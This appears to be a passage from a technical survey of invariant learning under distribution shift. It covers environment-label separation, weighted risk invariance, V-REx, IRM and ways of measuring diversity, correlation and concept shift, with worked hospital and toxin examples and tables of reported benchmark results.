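For a yes-or-no label, the relation becomes a formula for a probability. Goddard, Du and Xiang (2024), in *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data*, start from an effect whose mean, given the label and its other causes, is the same everywhere. Suppose that among patients with a certain dose, the marker X₂ averages 3 in severe cases (Y = 1) and 1 in mild ones (Y = 2). At a new hospital, it averages 1.5 over all patients with that dose. If p is the share of severe cases among them, then

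3p + 1(1 − p) = 1.5

p = (1.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.25

If the average at the training hospitals was 2.6, the share of severe cases among patients with this dose was 0.8 there. A classifier trained on those hospitals would label every patient with this dose severe, and at the new hospital it would be wrong about three quarters of them.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues used the same kind of equation to estimate how common each label is in a new environment. Here we solve it separately for each dose, so the relation between dose and illness can take any form at the new hospital.

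Goddard and colleagues tested the idea by predicting from census records who earns more than $50,000 a year and by predicting which mushrooms are edible. For income, they trained on people without a college degree and tested on graduates. For edibility, they trained on mushrooms from grass and urban habitats and tested on those from two other habitats. One version of their method predicts the effect with straight lines and the other with smooth curves.

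| Data | Training split or test habitat | Lines | Curves | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Split by birth in the US | 85.0% | 84.9% | 78.2% |
| Census | Split by identifying as Caucasian | 85.0% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Census | Split by regular overtime | 68.4% | 59.1% | 77.0% |
| Mushrooms | Meadows | 76.0% | 87.5% | 46.2% |
| Mushrooms | Paths | 88.1% | 90.9% | 11.8% |

All the census tests use college graduates, so the poor result with the overtime split shows how much performance depends on the choice of training environments. On the mushrooms from paths, logistic regression was wrong so often that reversing its predictions would have given 88.2% accuracy. The method came close to that accuracy without any labels from the new habitat. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set of features in either dataset, so it made no predictions.

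### Environment-label separation

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, extend this to any number of labels. They write the probability of label y in environment e as

Pₑ(Y = y given x) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x))

Here x stands for the values of a chosen set S of features. The function ρ is the same in every environment, so a model can learn it from labeled training data. The function ψ may differ between environments but does not involve the label, so unlabeled test data are enough to estimate it. This is called environment-label separation.

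Read literally, the definition excludes nothing, because ψ could simply be the list of label probabilities, and ρ could pick one from the list. It becomes useful only if we can compute ψ from the features alone. Goddard and Xiang achieve this with effects of Y. For each chosen effect X_c, the law of total probability gives

Eₑ[X_c given x] = Σ_y E[X_c given x, Y = y] · Pₑ(Y = y given x)

With L labels, they need L − 1 such equations, one for each effect. The last equation is that the probabilities add up to 1. In matrix form,

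ψₑ(x) = V(x) · Uₑ(x), and so Uₑ(x) = V(x)⁻¹ · ψₑ(x)

The vector ψₑ(x) contains the average of each effect at x, followed by a 1. V(x) has a row for each effect, containing that effect's average under each label, and a final row of ones. Uₑ(x) is the vector of label probabilities we want. In the marker example, V has rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), ψ is (1.5, 1), and the solution is (0.25, 0.75). The classifier then picks the most likely label, which is "mild".

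Goddard and Xiang prove that the separation holds under these conditions:

- Y is a direct cause of every chosen effect, and each effect has the same mechanism and noise distribution in all environments.
- S contains all the other direct causes of those effects, and nothing that Y influences.
- V(x) is invertible.

The mechanism of Y can change in any way without doing harm. An unmeasured cause of Y is harmless too, unless it also influences one of the chosen effects.

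Invertibility fails if an effect has the same average under both labels, and if the two averages are close, a small error in the effect's mean causes a large error in the estimated probability. An error of 0.1 in the marker's mean at the new hospital shifts the estimated probability by 0.05 when the averages are 3 and 1, but by 0.5 when they are 1.2 and 1.

The number of effects matters for a similar reason. Suppose the marker averages 1, 2 and 3 for three grades of illness. An average of 2 at the new hospital could mean that everyone has the middle grade, or that half the patients have the lowest and half the highest. When only one stable effect is available, Goddard and Xiang assume that the probabilities follow a logistic model and choose the parameters that best reproduce the effect's averages across the test patients. They describe this as a heuristic.

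The classifier uses the marker's average at each dose but not the patient's own reading, which seems to waste information. Suppose the marker is Gaussian with variance 1 in both groups and a patient at the new hospital has a reading of 3. That reading is 7.4 times as likely in a severe case as in a mild one, so it raises the probability of severe illness from 0.25 to 0.71. The stability conditions justify using the reading this way because they fix the marker's whole distribution given its causes. The linear method of Du and Xiang does use the individual reading.

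### Choosing the features, and the guarantee

In practice nobody hands the modeler the causal graph, so the algorithm tries every pair of a set of effects C and a set S. It gives each pair a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = estimated test risk + λ · (differences between training environments in the effects' average residuals)

The estimated risk is 1 minus the average probability that the classifier assigns to its own answers on the test data. This term rewards confidence, which is reasonable only if the probabilities are right. A wrong pair can produce an estimated probability of 1.2, and so a negative risk, unless the user limits the estimates to between 0 and 1. The second term guards against wrong pairs, but it compares only average residuals, and only in training. The number of pairs also grows exponentially with the number of features, so when there are many features, the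 user can search only some of the pairs.

The finite-sample theorem compares the chosen classifier with the one from the best valid pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, its test risk exceeds that benchmark by no more than the sum of four terms:

- the change in V⁻¹ between training and test for the chosen pair, times a constant
- the residual penalty of the best valid pair
- twice the largest estimation error in V⁻¹ and ψ over all the pairs
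- 4 · (Rademacher complexity) + 2B · √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

The Rademacher complexity measures how well the possible loss functions can fit random noise, B is the largest possible loss, and n is the number of unlabeled test examples. For B = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the square-root part alone is 0.086, or almost nine percentage points of error. More data can shrink this part, but the user can't estimate the first term from any amount of unlabeled data, because V at the new hospital depends on the labels there. The theorem therefore bounds the damage from an unstable effect but doesn't provide a way to detect one.

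### Simulations and the light tunnel

In the simulations of Goddard and Xiang, the coefficients that link the causes to the label lie between 1 and 2 in training and between −4 and 0 at test time. The causes' averages also change from positive to negative. With two labels and one stable effect, both the linear and the neural-network version of the method were right about 95% of the time. An ordinary neural network averaged about 45% and stabilized regression about 50%. Stabilized regression rarely found a set of features that passed its test, so its predictions were mostly guesses. With two to six labels, the method still did better than the baselines, though its accuracy fell when it had only one effect to use.

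The real data come from the light tunnel, a tabletop optical instrument in which a colored lamp shines through two polarizers onto light sensors. The task was to classify the brightness of the lamp's green component into three levels. Each of the three environments had a different brightness range, either low, medium or high. Goddard and Xiang trained on two environments and tested on the third, with 1,000 random subsamples for each choice of test environment. Their neural-network version had the highest accuracy in all three cases. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network averaged at most 50% when the test range was low or high, and 25% when it was medium, which is worse than guessing among three levels.

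These results support the method less strongly than the gaps suggest. None of the baselines uses the unlabeled test data, although methods that do, such as conditional invariant residual matching, already existed. The simulated effects also satisfy the stability condition exactly. In the light tunnel, the experimenters set the green brightness directly, so restricting its range is closer to a label-prior shift than to a change in how causes produce the label. The experiment shows that the method can exploit stable effects in a physical system, but the evidence that it can handle a changing relation between causes and label still comes from simulations.

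### What the method costs

The method needs enough unlabeled patients from the new hospital to estimate the marker's average at each dose, so it can't help the first patient who arrives. It also needs a variable that Y affects in the same way there as in the training hospitals. IRM drops the marker because the marker's relation to the illness may change, while matching assumes that this relation stays the same and allows the effect of the dose to change.

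The test features aren't always enough to tell which assumption is right. Suppose the regression of the marker on the dose has a slope of 4 at the new hospital. The illness may rise by 4 per unit of dose, with the marker still equal to Y plus noise and both noise variances equal to 1. Or the illness may rise by only 2, with a noise variance of 0.25 in Y, and a new laboratory test may make the marker equal to 2Y plus noise of variance 1. With Gaussian noise, both explanations produce the same joint distribution of doses and marker readings. Matching assumes the first, and if the second is true, its estimate of the dose's effect is twice the true value. Only labels from the new hospital or knowledge of its laboratory can show which explanation is correct.

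### Without unlabeled data or a stable effect

If neither is available, we can still aim for good performance on average. If future hospitals resemble the two in the opening example, half with a slope of 1 and half with a slope of 2, the best single predictor for squared error is 1.5X. ERM already finds this predictor, and an invariance penalty that pulls the slope towards zero only increases the average error.

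Slavutsky and Blei pursue this goal by treating hospitals as random draws from a population. Their model adds a random number γₑ to the score of every patient at hospital e, estimates how much γₑ varies, and averages over it to predict for a new hospital. For numerical labels with Gaussian noise, the prediction is the shared part of the model. For yes-or-no labels, averaging doesn't change which answer is more likely, but it moves the probability closer to 0.5. If the shared score corresponds to a probability of 0.88 and γₑ has a standard deviation of 2, the averaged probability is 0.78.

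A single number per hospital can represent patients who are all sicker by the same amount, but not a toxin that does more harm per dose. In a simulation where the slope also varied, the model fell short of the optimum but had a lower average risk than ERM, IRM and V-REx. It was also the most accurate at predicting whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test, in all four tasks. On one of these it scored 86.6%, compared with 64.9% for ERM and 65.3% for IRM.

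The molecule results may be weak evidence of robustness, however. The 86.6% accuracy did not vary across repetitions to three decimal places, as would happen if the model always gave the more common answer. If 13.4% of the molecules were active, a model that gave every molecule a 13.4% probability of being active would also be right 86.6% of the time. Its log loss would be 0.39, slightly better than the 0.43 that Slavutsky and Blei report.

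A few labels from the new environment can do more, particularly if only part of the relation has changed. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) splits a linear relation that changes over time into a fixed part and a changing part, much as ACTIR separates stable from unstable features. The new labels are then needed only to estimate the changing part. Suppose Y = aX₁ + 3X₂ + noise, where only a changes and the inputs and noise are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. With ten labeled patients, estimating a alone adds 0.13 on average to the lowest possible mean squared error, while estimating both coefficients from scratch adds 0.29.

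## Inputs of unequal noisiness whose frequency shifts (2024 onward)

Suppose patients not exposed to the toxin are all in similar health, while exposed patients range from slightly to gravely ill. Let X be 1 for exposed patients and 0 for the rest, and let the illness Y have a variance of 9 among the exposed and 1 among the others. P(Y given X), including the group means and variances, is the same at every hospital, so the label noise depends on the input but not on the hospital. Only the share of exposed patients differs, at 10% in the first hospital and 90% in the second.

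A model that predicts the exact mean illness of each group has these risks:

first hospital: 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 9 = 1.8

second hospital: 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 9 = 8.2

No model that uses only exposure can do better at either hospital, but V-REx penalizes the difference in risk between them. Suppose a blood marker is also available, equal to Y plus noise with variance 4 at the first hospital and 6 at the second. Using the marker as the prediction gives risks of 4 and 6. Both models have an average risk of 5, but the variance of the risks is 10.24 for exposure and 1 for the marker, so the marker has the lower V-REx objective at any positive penalty weight.

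*GRIT* (2025) separates the two reasons a risk can rise by using an intermediate distribution, which combines the stable features and labels of the first environment with the unstable features of the second. For the exposure model, the risk is 1.8 at the first hospital, 1.8 under the intermediate distribution and 8.2 at the second hospital, so the entire increase comes from the mix of patients. For the marker model, the three risks are 4, 6 and 6, so the entire increase comes from the marker. V-REx uses only the risks at the two hospitals.

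*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* excludes inputs of unequal noisiness from its general theorem about recovering the causal mechanism by assuming that the lowest achievable risk is the same at every input. That assumption holds in one of the paper's experiments, which uses Colored MNIST with the same 25% label noise for every digit. Krueger and colleagues changed how often the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7 appeared in the environments and tried 340 random settings of the training parameters for each method. At a strong imbalance, V-REx did better than chance in 23.7% of the trials, and IRM never did.

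### Weighting each hospital by the other's patients

Wong, Gleason and colleagues proposed a correction at a 2023 workshop, in *Weighted Risk Invariance for Density-Aware Domain Generalization*, and developed it in their 2024 paper *Weighted Risk Invariance*. They compare weighted risks, in which each patient at one hospital counts in proportion to how common such patients are at the other. For the exposure model, this gives

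first hospital: 0.9 · 0.1 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.9 · 9 = 0.9

second hospital: 0.1 · 0.9 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.1 · 9 = 0.9

The weights at each hospital add up to 0.18 on average. Dividing 0.9 by 0.18 gives 5, which is the risk in a population where half the patients are exposed. The marker's weighted risks are 0.72 and 1.08, so the penalty now falls on the marker instead of exposure.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives the general rule. Let pᵢ and pⱼ be the densities of the stable features in two environments, and choose weights α and β so that

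α(x) · pᵢ(x) = β(x) · pⱼ(x) for every value x of the stable features

If P(Y given the stable features) is the same in both environments, any predictor that uses only those features has the same weighted risk in both. Its expected loss at each x is the same in both environments, and the weights make each x count as much in one average as in the other.

The proposition does not require an accurate predictor, so it also covers a straight line fitted to a curved relation, provided the line uses only stable features. It does not cover noise that differs between hospitals for patients with the same x.

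Many weights satisfy the rule. One option is to leave the first hospital unweighted and weight the second by the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ. In the example, unexposed patients at the second hospital then get a weight of 9 and exposed ones a weight of 1/9. With these weights, 1,000 patients carry about as much information as 123 unweighted ones. Weighting each hospital by the other's density leaves the equivalent of 360 unweighted patients at each, and the method still works if one hospital has a type of patient that the other lacks. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) had already weighted both training and test samples because ratios do poorly when they are large or when neither support contains the other. Wong and colleagues choose density weights for the same reasons.

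The weights must depend on the stable features alone. Matching the hospitals on the marker as well makes the exposure model's risks unequal. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and we weight the first hospital's patients so that exposure and marker readings have the same joint distribution as at the second. The second hospital's marker is noisier, so extreme readings get more weight. At the first hospital, patients with extreme readings also tend to have extreme illness, so the exposure model's weighted risk is 9.07 there, compared with 8.2 at the second. Matching on exposure alone gives 8.2 at both.

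### How many environments are enough

Equal weighted risks do not guarantee that a predictor ignores spurious features, so Wong and colleagues prove a second result, which gives conditions under which they do in linear regression. In their model, Y is a linear function of the stable features plus noise, and each spurious feature is a multiple of Y plus noise, where both the multiple and the noise depend on the environment. Theorem 1 states that if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments are in general position, a linear predictor with equal weighted risks puts no weight on the spurious features.

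The definition of general position, unlike the theorem, requires more than twice as many pairs of environments as spurious features. With one spurious feature, the theorem requires two environments and the definition requires three.

Two hospitals can be too few to rule out a spurious predictor. Suppose X has variance 1 at both hospitals, and Y is X plus noise of variance 1. The marker is Y plus noise at the first hospital and 2Y plus noise at the second, where the noise has variance 1 at both. Since X has the same distribution at both, the density ratios are all 1. The predictor ½X + ½(marker) has a risk of ½ at both hospitals, while the causal predictor has a risk of 1. Requiring equal weighted risks therefore doesn't exclude the spurious predictor, and minimizing risk selects it over the causal one. If a third hospital's marker is 3Y plus noise, the spurious predictor has a risk of 1.5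 there, and the causal predictor has the lowest risk of those with equal weighted risks at all three hospitals.

The theorem also assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance at every input, so it excludes the case the method was designed for. Proposition 1 covers unequal noise, but it shows only that the stable predictor passes.

### Learning the weights and the predictor together

The weights require the density of the stable features, and the method is supposed to find out which features are stable. Wong and colleagues handle this by training a predictor and one density network per environment in alternation. The predictor uses a representation Φ, and each density network assigns a value dₑ(Φ(X)) to an input. Both kinds of network minimize

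Σₑ Rₑ + λ · Σ over pairs (Rᵢⱼ − Rⱼᵢ)² + β · Σₑ Eₑ[−log dₑ(Φ(X))]

Here Rᵢⱼ is the risk in environment i with each example weighted by dⱼ, and β is now the weight of the last term. One training step improves the predictor with the densities held fixed, and the other improves the densities with the predictor held fixed. If all the weights were equal, the second term would be the V-REx penalty up to a constant.

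The last term discourages weights of zero, which would make every weighted risk zero and so satisfy the condition for any predictor. The logarithm penalizes very small densities, and the networks' outputs also have a lower limit.

These measures don't rule out subtler ways around the penalty. Unlike a true density, the outputs of a general density network don't have to integrate to 1. If the network for the second hospital gives every patient 0.9 and the network for the first gives every patient 0.6, the marker's weighted risks are 0.9 · 4 and 0.6 · 6. Both equal 3.6, so the penalty is zero even though the predictor still uses the marker. The log term increases the loss for this solution, but whether training avoids it depends on β and λ.

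No one has proved that the alternation converges to the stable features. The most direct evidence that it can comes from a small linear model with one stable and one spurious feature, both Gaussian. Wong and colleagues calculated the exact density of the features the model was using at each stage. The weight on the spurious feature fell to zero, even when training started with all the weight on it. With images, no one can calculate the exact density, and estimating it in many dimensions is known to be difficult.

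The method also needs shared support, as IRM does. Patients of a type that only one hospital has get zero weight, so the ERM term alone determines how the model treats them. The penalty weakens well before the overlap disappears. If 1% and 99% of the patients are exposed instead of 10% and 90%, the squared difference between the marker's weighted risks falls from 0.13 to 0.0016, so λ has to be about 80 times as large to have the same effect.

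### Why IRM needs more data

IRM compares only means, so it does not reject exposure in the example. Wong and colleagues accept that IRM learns an invariant predictor as data grows to infinity, but they object that it needs too much data when the stable features shift.

They attribute this to averaging. IRMv1 penalizes the average gradient over an environment, so a predictor that misuses a spurious feature on only a few inputs barely changes that average. Gradients of opposite sign can also cancel. But weighted risks are averages too, so averaging can be only part of the explanation. Another part may be that the density weights concentrate on inputs that both environments contain, where a comparison is possible.

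To measure the effect, they moved the means of a stable feature in two environments up to 2 units apart. At each distance, they searched for classifiers that relied slightly on a spurious feature and had close to the lowest ERM loss, then recorded the smallest penalty among them. The IRM penalty changed considerably with distance, while the weighted penalty changed less. In a separate simulation with a large shift, their method needed relatively little data to find the stable classifier, but IRM still chose a spurious one at the largest sample size. This result is consistent with IRM needing more data, but the simulation didn't include samples large enough to show IRM succeeding.

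### Gaussian simulations

The main illustration has one stable and one spurious feature. The label is 1 if the stable feature plus standard Gaussian noise is positive, so inputs whose stable feature is near zero are the hardest to classify. The stable feature has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 in one training environment, 0.5 in the other and 3 at test time. The spurious feature averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and these signs switch at test time.

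From these distributions we can work out how often two simple rules are wrong:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the stable feature | 15% | 35% | 10% |
| Sign of the spurious feature | 2% | 31% | 84% |

With 10,000 points per environment, the weighted method's decision boundary depended mostly on the stable feature, while V-REx and IRM relied more on the spurious one. Wong and colleagues chose the penalty weights by eye to make each method look as invariant as possible, so the comparison is more an illustration than a test.

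In a larger simulation with ten stable and ten spurious dimensions, five classes and four training environments, the weighted method helped most when the stable features did not shift, although in theory it should help most when they do. When the stable features had the same distribution everywhere, the method reached 55.9% test accuracy, against 52.5% for V-REx, 52.4% for IRM and 51.3% for ERM. Its lead over V-REx shrank as the means of the stable features moved apart, and at the largest distance V-REx was ahead, 56.8% to 56.1%.

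### Colored digits with unequal label noise

Wong and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST with unequal noise by changing 5% of the labels of the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 and 25% of the labels of the others. In a second version, they also put 65% of the four cleaner digits into the first training environment and 5% into the second. By my calculation, those digits make up about 78% of the first environment and 6% of the second, so a classifier that identified every shape correctly would still be wrong about 9% of the time in the first and 24% in the second. A rule based on color is wrong 20% and 10% of the time, so its error rate differs less between the two environments.

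The penalties follow the same pattern on a simplified dataset whose only two inputs are the digit and the color. With the shifted mix of digits, V-REx's penalty was 0.0011 for the best digit-only predictor and 0.0004 for the best color-only predictor. The weighted penalty was zero for the digit-only predictor and 0.0008 for the color-only one.

On the images themselves, the test accuracies were:

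| Method | Same mix of digits | Shifted mix of digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

V-REx lost nine points under the shift, IRM lost six, and the weighted method lost less than one, as the theory predicts. But the weighted method was already almost eight points ahead without the shift, when the V-REx penalty for the digit is also zero, so that part of its lead must have another source. All four methods also had a validation set from the test environment, which a user would not normally have.

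Wong and colleagues got less convincing results when they used the learned densities to pick out digits flipped into shapes absent from training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the densities scored 0.595 and the IRM classifier's confidence scored 0.565.

### Natural images

On five image datasets from DomainBed, the weighted method averaged 62.5%, ERM 62.0%, V-REx 61.0% and IRM 60.1%. Most of its lead over the other two invariance penalties comes from DomainNet, where it scored 32.8%, V-REx 26.6% and IRM 22.7%. ERM did better than all three there, with 33.5%. On the other four datasets, all four methods averaged between 69.2% and 69.9%. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples and makes no causal assumptions, averaged 62.6% across all five.

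These experiments used features from a network already trained with ERM, and the density networks received all of those features, stable or not. Wong and colleagues report that this gave the most consistent results. But the weights could then depend on spurious features, which Proposition 1 does not allow.

### Work from 2026

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, also weight the examples within each environment, but they do so to emphasize examples on which the predictor does badly. A second network learns the weights, which apply to both the prediction loss and an IRM-style penalty. In simulations where a spurious correlation reversed and the features became noisier, worst-group accuracy in the hardest setting was 68.4% with the weights in both terms and 60.5% with them only in the prediction loss.

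This method does not replace density weighting. The second network calculates its weights from the whole input, so they can depend on spurious features and cause a stable predictor to incur a penalty. High losses may also come from noise that no model can reduce, so the method limits how much weight a few examples can receive.

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, create environments from a single dataset by weighting the examples according to the model's predictions. They penalize the model if its risk changes between these environments. The risk stays the same under all such weights exactly when the mean squared error is the same at every predicted value. In a linear simulation with one cause and one effect of Y, ERM's error was 2.9 on data like the training data and between 8.9 and 13.9 after changes to the effect. The penalized model's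 error was about 4.0 in every case.

The method assumes that the noise in Y is independent of the causal prediction, and the toxin example violates this. The exposure model has a mean squared error of 1 for unexposed patients and 9 for exposed ones, so the penalty rejects it even within one hospital. A version for several environments lets the noise level differ between hospitals, but not between patients in the same hospital. Weighted risk invariance, by contrast, was designed for noise that differs between patients and cannot handle noise levels that differ between hospitals.

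*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains a network to estimate the density of the inputs but still uses the unweighted variance of the risks across constructed environments as its invariance term. If one environment contains more of the noisy inputs than another, this term penalizes an exact stable predictor, as V-REx does.

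## Several kinds of shift at once or of unknown kind (2020 to 2026)

Hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. One may treat more patients exposed to the toxin, so more of its patients are ill, and it may also send its blood samples to a different laboratory. Each remedy in the earlier sections targets one kind of difference, and some remedies interfere with each other.

### Remedies that conflict

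Suppose 80% of exposed patients and 20% of unexposed patients fall ill at both hospitals. Half of the patients at the first hospital had contact with the toxin, and a third at the second, so 50% and 40% are ill. A blood test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at both. Exposure causes the illness, the illness causes the test result, and both relations are stable. Rebalancing the labels has these effects:

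| Probability of illness given | As collected | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.86 |
| Positive test | 0.80 and 0.73 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Exposure and a positive test | 0.94 and 0.94 | 0.94 and 0.96 |

If the hospitals record only the test, IRM needs the rebalanced data. If they also record exposure, rebalancing makes IRM reject a pair of features that it would otherwise accept. So whether to rebalance the labels depends on which features the model receives as well as how the hospitals differ.

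Equal risks involve a different trade-off, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* illustrates with an example that has three types of input. In the toxin example, these could be patients who are unexposed, lightly exposed or heavily exposed. Suppose hospitals A and B differ only in the share of heavily exposed patients who fall ill, which is 60% at one and 80% at the other. With cross-entropy loss, equal risks at A and B require the model to give these patients a 50% probability of illness, which hedges against a rate that keeps changing. If hospital C differs from A only in its mix of unexposed and lightly exposed patients, equal risks at A and C require the average loss to be the same for those two groups.

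V-REx penalizes differences in loss between groups, which helps if the model underfits one group but does harm if that group is inherently harder to predict. Suppose 10% of unexposed and 40% of lightly exposed patients fall ill. The lowest possible log losses are 0.33 and 0.67, so a V-REx penalty strict enough to equalize them has to raise the loss for unexposed patients to 0.67, for example by giving them a 49% probability of illness. IRM can leave their probability at 10%.

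### Colored digits with an added imbalance

Krueger and colleagues tested mixed shifts on three variants of Colored MNIST. Color is as misleading as in the original benchmark, but the training environments also differ by a second imbalance. A parameter p sets the size of this imbalance. At p = 0.5 there is none, and at p = 0 the environments share no values of the imbalanced feature.

| Variant | What p measures | V-REx settings that beat chance | IRM settings that beat chance |
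|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Share of digits 0 to 4 | 4.4% at p = 0.1 | None |
| Digit imbalance | Share of 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 0 and 5 removed | 23.7% at p = 0.1 | None |
| Color imbalance | Share of red digits in one of two reds, and of green digits in one of two greens | 2.0% at p = 0.2 | None |

The class imbalance also changes the label frequencies. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, an environment with 10% low digits has 30% low labels.

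V-REx did better than IRM on all three variants with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM. The table comes from the search over 340 random settings mentioned in the previous section, which Krueger and colleagues ran at each value of p to check that poor settings were not the cause. V-REx again did better, but 4.4% of the 340 combinations is only 15, and 2.0% is 7. A user without labels from the test environment would have no reliable way to find these combinations.

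At high values of p, more settings in the search succeeded for IRM than for V-REx, because V-REx more often learned to predict the opposite of what the color suggests. That rule does well at test time, so a run counted as a success only if its training accuracy was also higher than its test accuracy.

The timing of the penalty strongly affected both methods. If the penalty becomes strong before the network has learned useful features, it pushes the network towards a constant prediction. If it comes too late, the network has already memorized the training examples, so all the losses and both penalties are close to zero. Long training with ERM alone drove both penalties down. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when accuracy on held-out training data begins to fall behind accuracy on the data used for fitting. A user can observe this without test data, but the evidence for this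 rule comes from one task.

V-REx's advantage over IRM also depends on every digit having the same label noise. The advantage disappeared when Wong and colleagues varied the noise between digits (see the previous section).

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, proposed sorting datasets by two quantities. Both concern the features that do not determine the label, such as the background in an animal photograph. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has feature values that only one environment contains. Correlation shift measures how much the label probabilities change at values that both contain. For a training distribution p and a test distribution q,

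diversity shift = ½ · Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values z found in only one environment

correlation shift = ½ · Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y given z) − q(y given z)|, over values z found in both

For continuous features, integrals replace the sums over z. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and 90% of the training animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. If only 10% do at test time, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If 40% of the test animals of each species are then moved onto snow, which never appears in training, the diversity shift rises to 0.2. The correlation shift falls to 0.62 because fewer test pictures have a familiar background.

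The two quantities leave out several shifts that matter for invariance penalties. Ye and colleagues assume that the stable features always have the same relation to the label, which excludes changes in label noise and in the mechanism of Y. They also assume equal label frequencies and suggest reweighting the data where these differ. In the exposure example, that reweighting would create a correlation shift. Both quantities are also zero for a covariate shift that changes only how often shared inputs occur, although *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still uses the distinction, describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift.

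Ye and colleagues ran ERM and 15 alternatives on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. The table shows average test accuracies for some of these methods. It lists Colored MNIST separately from the other two correlation-shift datasets, CelebA (photographs of faces) and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles).

| Method | Four diversity-shift datasets | Colored MNIST | CelebA and NICO |
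|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 29.9% | 79.7% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| V-REx | 70.0% | 56.3% | 79.4% |
| Minimizing the largest group risk | 68.9% | 32.5% | 79.3% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 69.6% | 24.5% | 77.7% |
| Representation self-challenging | 71.1% | 28.6% | 80.1% |

Ye and colleagues gave each method a point for every dataset on which it beat ERM by more than ERM's error bar and took one away for every dataset on which it fell short by more than that. No method had a positive total on both the diversity-shift and the correlation-shift datasets. V-REx scored −1 on diversity shift and +1 on correlation shift. Representation self-challenging, which trains a network while suppressing the features it relies on most, scored +2 on diversity shift and −1 on correlation shift.

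The researchers conclude that the kind of shift determines which methods work, but the accuracies support this only weakly. IRM and V-REx have a large advantage on Colored MNIST and none on the photographs, so their advantage may depend on how artificial the dataset is. The scores also depend on tiny differences, since a lead of 0.1 points counted as a win on one dataset where ERM's error bar was 0.0. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, the researchers chose the settings using labels from the test environment.

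Estimating the two shifts takes labeled test data too, so a hospital that has no diagnoses yet can't use the estimates to choose its model. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell from an input and its label which environment an example comes from, and then compare the densities of the features it has learned. This can reveal shifts that people don't notice. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs that looks like the original ImageNet, yet Ye and colleagues found some correlation shift between them.

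### Measuring concept shift without shared inputs

If two environments have no inputs in common, the change in P(Y given X) has no definite value, because neither environment's data determine the label distribution at the other's inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, compare label distributions at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. Their method uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another by moving probability from point to point with the least total movement. A small extra term makes the solution unique. The total movement is the covariate shift. The solution also pairs inputs from the two environments, and the concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions within these pairs.

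Both quantities appear in a bound on the error in the new environment:

new error ≤ old error + (steepness of the loss in X) · covariate shift + (steepness of the loss in Y) · concept shift

This method requires knowing a sensible measure of distance between inputs, and its estimates again need labels from both environments. The concept shift it measures can also differ from the change in mechanism. Suppose every patient at one hospital received a dose of 1, every patient at another received a dose of 2, and illness equals the dose at both. The covariate shift is 1, and the measured concept shift is also 1 because the paired patients differ in illness by 1, even though the mechanism is the same. If an antidote at the second hospital then reduces illness by 1, the mechanism has changed, but the measured concept shift falls to zero.

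This behavior is right for the bound, because the predictor that equals the dose has an error of 1 at the hospital with the antidote, which is exactly what the bound allows. But in both cases the number is misleading for deciding whether an invariance penalty should let a predictor rely on the dose.

### Giving more weight to difficult examples

The environment-conditioned reweighting of Wang and colleagues, which the previous section introduced, tries to handle both kinds of shift without measuring either. In each environment, the objective is

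weighted risk + λ · |derivative of the weighted risk| − β · (distance of the weights from uniform)

The derivative is the same as in IRMv1. One network makes the predictions and minimizes the average of this objective over the environments, while a second network sets the weights and maximizes it. The weights in each environment add up to 1, so no environment can dominate the others.

If the second network could set each example's weight freely, based only on its loss, every weight would be proportional to e^(loss/β). If 90 of 100 photographs show an animal on its usual background, and a model gives the usual animal a probability of 0.9, the losses are 0.105 for those 90 and 2.303 for the other 10. With β = 1, each of the 10 gets nine times as much weight as each of the 90, so the two groups have equal total weight and the background no longer predicts the animal.

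This method assumes that examples are difficult because they contradict a spurious feature. If the model instead recognizes the animals by shape and the 10 exceptions are labeling mistakes, the same weights make shape useless. The second network offers some protection because it receives only the input and can't easily single out random labeling mistakes. On CelebA with 10% of the training labels corrupted, the corrupted examples got 0.99 times their proportional share of the weight, compared with more than twice their share under two rules that pick the examples with the highest losses.

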